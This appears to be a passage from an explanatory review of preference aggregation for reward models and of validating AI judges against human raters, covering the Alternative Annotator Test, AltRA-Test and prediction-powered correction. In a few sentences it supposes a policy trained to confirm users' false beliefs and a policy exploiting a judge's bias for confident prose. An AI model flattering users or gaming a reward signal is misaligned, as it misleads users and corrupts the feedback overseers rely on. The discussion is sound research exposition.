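The best argument for the Borda result is that always giving A would leave 45 per cent of raters with the answer they like least, whereas everyone ranks B first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and a company with one chatbot for everybody may reasonably want that. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme views would gain the most influence.

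A common score is also easier to inspect and needs less data about each user. Shirali and colleagues point out that a common score may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A personalised reward model might learn that a user likes being told his false beliefs are correct, and training would then reward the policy for confirming them.

Critics of the Borda rule usually object that it rewards bland options. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, although either long or short ones would satisfy people more on average. But medium summaries win only 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so the score gap would be tiny and training would hardly favour them.

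Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a paragraph about the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20 per cent, who learn how to pay for college. Including the paragraph raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but users vote 80–20 against it, so the policy learns to leave it out.

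Here the developer may not need a separate reward model for each person. The disagreement comes from a fact about the user that is missing from the model's input, so the chatbot could ask about family income before it answers. If raters then judge conversations that include the student's reply, a single score can favour mentioning the grant to the students who need it and leaving it out for the others.

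## Can AI models replace human raters in a validation study?

An *AI judge*, a language model that rates answers in place of a person, is cheap and fast, and it doesn't get tired. Human ratings take much longer to collect. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) cites large sets of word ratings that needed 800 to 2,000 participants and took 6 to 15 weeks.

A reward model is usually a language model, like the AI judge, so the two may make the same mistakes, including any they inherited from similar base models. Suppose each picks the answer people prefer in 75 per cent of pairs. They would agree with each other on 62.5 per cent of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on every pair if their mistakes were identical. A developer who finds 95 per cent agreement therefore needs people's ratings to tell whether both models are very accurate or both are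 wrong about mostly the same quarter of pairs.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether language models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves match how they behave, using human ratings of their behaviour as the main standard and AI judges' ratings as a second one. On "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. If the study had used only AI judges, the responsiveness questions would have looked well supported.

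Noise in the ratings doesn't seem to explain the low figure of 0.18, because correcting for it raises the figure only to 0.26. The link between self-descriptions and AI judges also remained after adjustments for length and formatting. But the comparison is based on 25 models and one test that barely reached significance, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, not established.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

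Mangiaterra and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "lawyers are sharks". The models rated how familiar the metaphors were, how easily they brought a picture to mind (*imageability*) and how easy they were to understand. The researchers ran everything twice and compared the ratings with those that people had given in earlier studies. These are some of the results from OpenAI's programming interface (API):

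| Model | Quality and language | Correlation between its two runs | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Comprehensibility, English | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | Familiarity, Italian | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Imageability, English | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Familiarity, Italian | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Across all the API results, the two runs correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, while the correlation between model and human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.79. GPT-3.5 Turbo's familiarity ratings for Italian metaphors correlated almost perfectly between runs but hardly agreed with people's ratings. Unreliable human ratings can't explain the low agreement, since GPT-4o's correlation with people reached 0.65 on the same metaphors.

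The high repeatability is little evidence of the quality of the models' judgement, because the team had set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. On the ChatGPT website, where they couldn't change that setting, the correlation between runs fell to between 0.66 and 0.91.

Mangiaterra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT models, especially larger ones, can replace or supplement human raters of metaphors. They have some independent evidence, since GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted how quickly people responded to metaphors almost as well as human ratings did. But human imageability ratings predicted a brain response in a simple analysis, while the models' ratings did not. A model that rates one quality well enough may therefore fail on another, even with the same items. Newer models may well do better, but running them twice wouldn't show whether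 they do.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

How closely must a judge agree with people before it can replace them? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing it with individual human raters:

1. At least three people and the AI judge label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
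3. The researcher calculates how often each did at least as well as the other, then subtracts an allowance from the person's figure because human labels cost more. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's reduced figure.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

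Suppose Ana does better than the judge on 14 of 100 items, the judge does better on 10, and they tie on 76. Ana then does at least as well as the judge on 90 per cent of items, and the judge does at least as well as Ana on 86 per cent. If Ana is an expert, the allowance cuts her figure to 70, and the judge's 16-point lead is significant (p < 0.001). If she is a crowdworker, her figure falls only to 80, and the judge's six-point lead is not significant (p ≈ 0.11). The same labels can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. A judge that passes is good enough for its price, but it may still be somewhat worse than every person it beat after the allowance.

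Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare conversations with two chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to a reward model's. But the MT-Bench result is noisy, because each comparison has only about two expert labels, so setting one expert aside usually leaves only one other to measure agreement with.

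Ordinary accuracy would have led to different conclusions. GPT-4o failed the test even though it matched the experts' majority on 68 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a word-association task where it matched the majority on only 39 per cent of items. That task has 16 possible answers, and any two people agreed a third of the time, so 39 per cent was respectable.

The results also varied within datasets. When the models judged emotional support for queer teenagers, they all rated sensitivity well, but they all failed on four of the other nine qualities. A developer would need to test each quality separately.

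### What a pass assumes about the people

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in large rating projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI judge's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10 per cent. If Krippendorff's alpha among the people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes only if the data rule out a larger fall with reasonable confidence.

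They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on up to 20 datasets each. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 per cent), or 95 (47 per cent) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass.

One dataset of images had independently known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when items have a right answer and people usually find it.

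Alpha was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets, in which people compared AI-generated outputs. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once alpha fell below 0.1, because its answers could hardly lower the agreement further. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests take the human raters' shared answer as the standard. If the raters are careless or unqualified, a mediocre judge can beat them, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters on purpose. If all the raters favour long answers, a judge that also favours them will pass.

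A model can also pass without reflecting a minority's views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score on their main measure. Four models passed on the DICES chatbot-safety data when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing each group separately suits a developer who wants to represent several groups, but it requires at least three raters from each group for every item.

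### When more than one rating is defensible

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases in which one person could reasonably give an answer more than one rating. If the form accepts only one rating, a human rater and an AI judge may choose different ratings even when they assess the answer in the same way.

Suppose people and two AI judges say whether each of 100 replies is too blunt. On 40 replies, everyone would accept either "yes" or "no". When forced to choose, the people and the second judge say "no" to all 40, while the first judge says "yes" to all 40. Each of the other 60 replies has only one defensible rating, and the first judge gets 57 of them right while the second gets 48.

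| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the rating people ticked | 57% | 88% |
| Gives a rating people would accept | 97% | 88% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the judge that makes four times as many real mistakes. Letting raters tick every rating they would accept avoids this. But the judge's tendency to rate borderline cases "yes" still matters if a company will use the ratings to decide which replies to block, so the developer should report both rows.

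### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Developers can combine human ratings with those of an AI judge. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of AI ratings. Suppose an AI judge approves 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers, it approves 78 per cent and people approve 70 per cent. The judge's approval rate was 8 points too high on the 500, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 8, or 72 per cent.

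Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general version of the formula, which for this example becomes:

corrected rate = people's rate on the 500 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 500)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + (80 − 78), again 72 per cent. With λ = 0, the estimate leaves out the judge's ratings and is 70 per cent.

The judge helps more when it agrees with people more often on individual answers. With human ratings alone, the margin of error would be about 4.0 percentage points. If the judge and the people disagree on 12 per cent of the 500 answers, the correction with λ = 1 reduces the margin to 3.1 points, about what 860 human ratings would give. If they disagree on 30 per cent, the same correction increases the margin to 4.8 points, and the developer would do better with a smaller λ.

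The estimate is unbiased if the 500 answers are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000. Suppose half of the 10,000 are long, and the judge overstates approval by 8 points for short answers and 20 points for long ones. If people rate only short answers, the correction still gives 72 per cent, but the true rate is 66. Tuning the judge on the 500 human ratings would also bias the estimate, because the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest.

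Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. It doesn't show which answers the judge overrated, and it moves the estimate towards the views of whoever rated the 500 answers.

### Using the correction in training

The same idea can stretch a small number of human labels when training a reward model. At each training step, Frankel and colleagues calculate three possible changes to the model: one from human labels on a small batch, one from AI labels on the same batch, and one from AI labels on a larger batch. They then combine them as in this version of the approval example:

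estimate = 78 + a × (70 − 78) + b × (80 − 78)

Here a sets how much of the judge's error to correct, and b how much to rely on the larger batch. With both at 1, the result is 72. Earlier methods fixed a at 1 to avoid bias. Frankel and colleagues prove that this normally leaves some random error that depends on the number of human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds. They therefore allow a partial correction. When AI labels are plentiful, the best value is:

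a = bias² / (bias² + unexplained variance / number of human labels)

The unexplained variance is the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can't predict. In the approval example with 12 per cent disagreement, it is about 0.105 and the bias is 0.08. With 500 human ratings, *a* is 0.97, which is nearly a full correction. With ten ratings, *a* is 0.38, because an apparent 8-point error could easily be due to chance.

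In practice, developers don't know the bias in advance, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods when human feedback is scarce, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The trade-off is riskier in training than the formula suggests. The formula counts bias and random error equally at each step, but only random errors tend to cancel out over many steps. If the AI judge overrates confident prose, a partial correction would teach the reward model some of that preference, and a policy could then exploit it. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the bias. With either version, the developer should test the finished reward model on separate human labels.

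### When human raters use AI

All of these methods assume that the human labels came from humans. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a September 2026 report by the technology news site 404 Media that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The passages Schwartz quotes don't include how many contractors were dismissed or what they had used AI for. Someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up a written explanation may still have chosen the better answer herself. The dismissals therefore show that the problem exists, but not how many labels it affects.

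Even a modest share of copied labels would distort a validation study. Suppose that in the approval example, 20 per cent of the 500 "human" ratings came from the same AI judge. The measured human approval rate would rise from 70 to about 71.6 per cent, and the corrected estimate from 72 to 73.6. If the judge really matched people on 88 per cent of answers, it would appear to match them on 90.4 per cent. The Alternative Annotator Test would also be easier to pass, because the judge would partly be compared with itself.

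The usual quality checks, such as filtering out inconsistent raters, could increase the share of AI labels. A contractor who copies a chatbot's choices will probably answer repeated items consistently and pass simple attention checks, so she may look more reliable than a colleague who reads every answer.

A more useful check is to have some raters label a random sample of the items in a supervised session without AI tools. If the unsupervised labels match a popular chatbot's choices 90 per cent of the time and the supervised labels match them only 75 per cent of the time, the developer shouldn't treat the unsupervised labels as independent human judgements.
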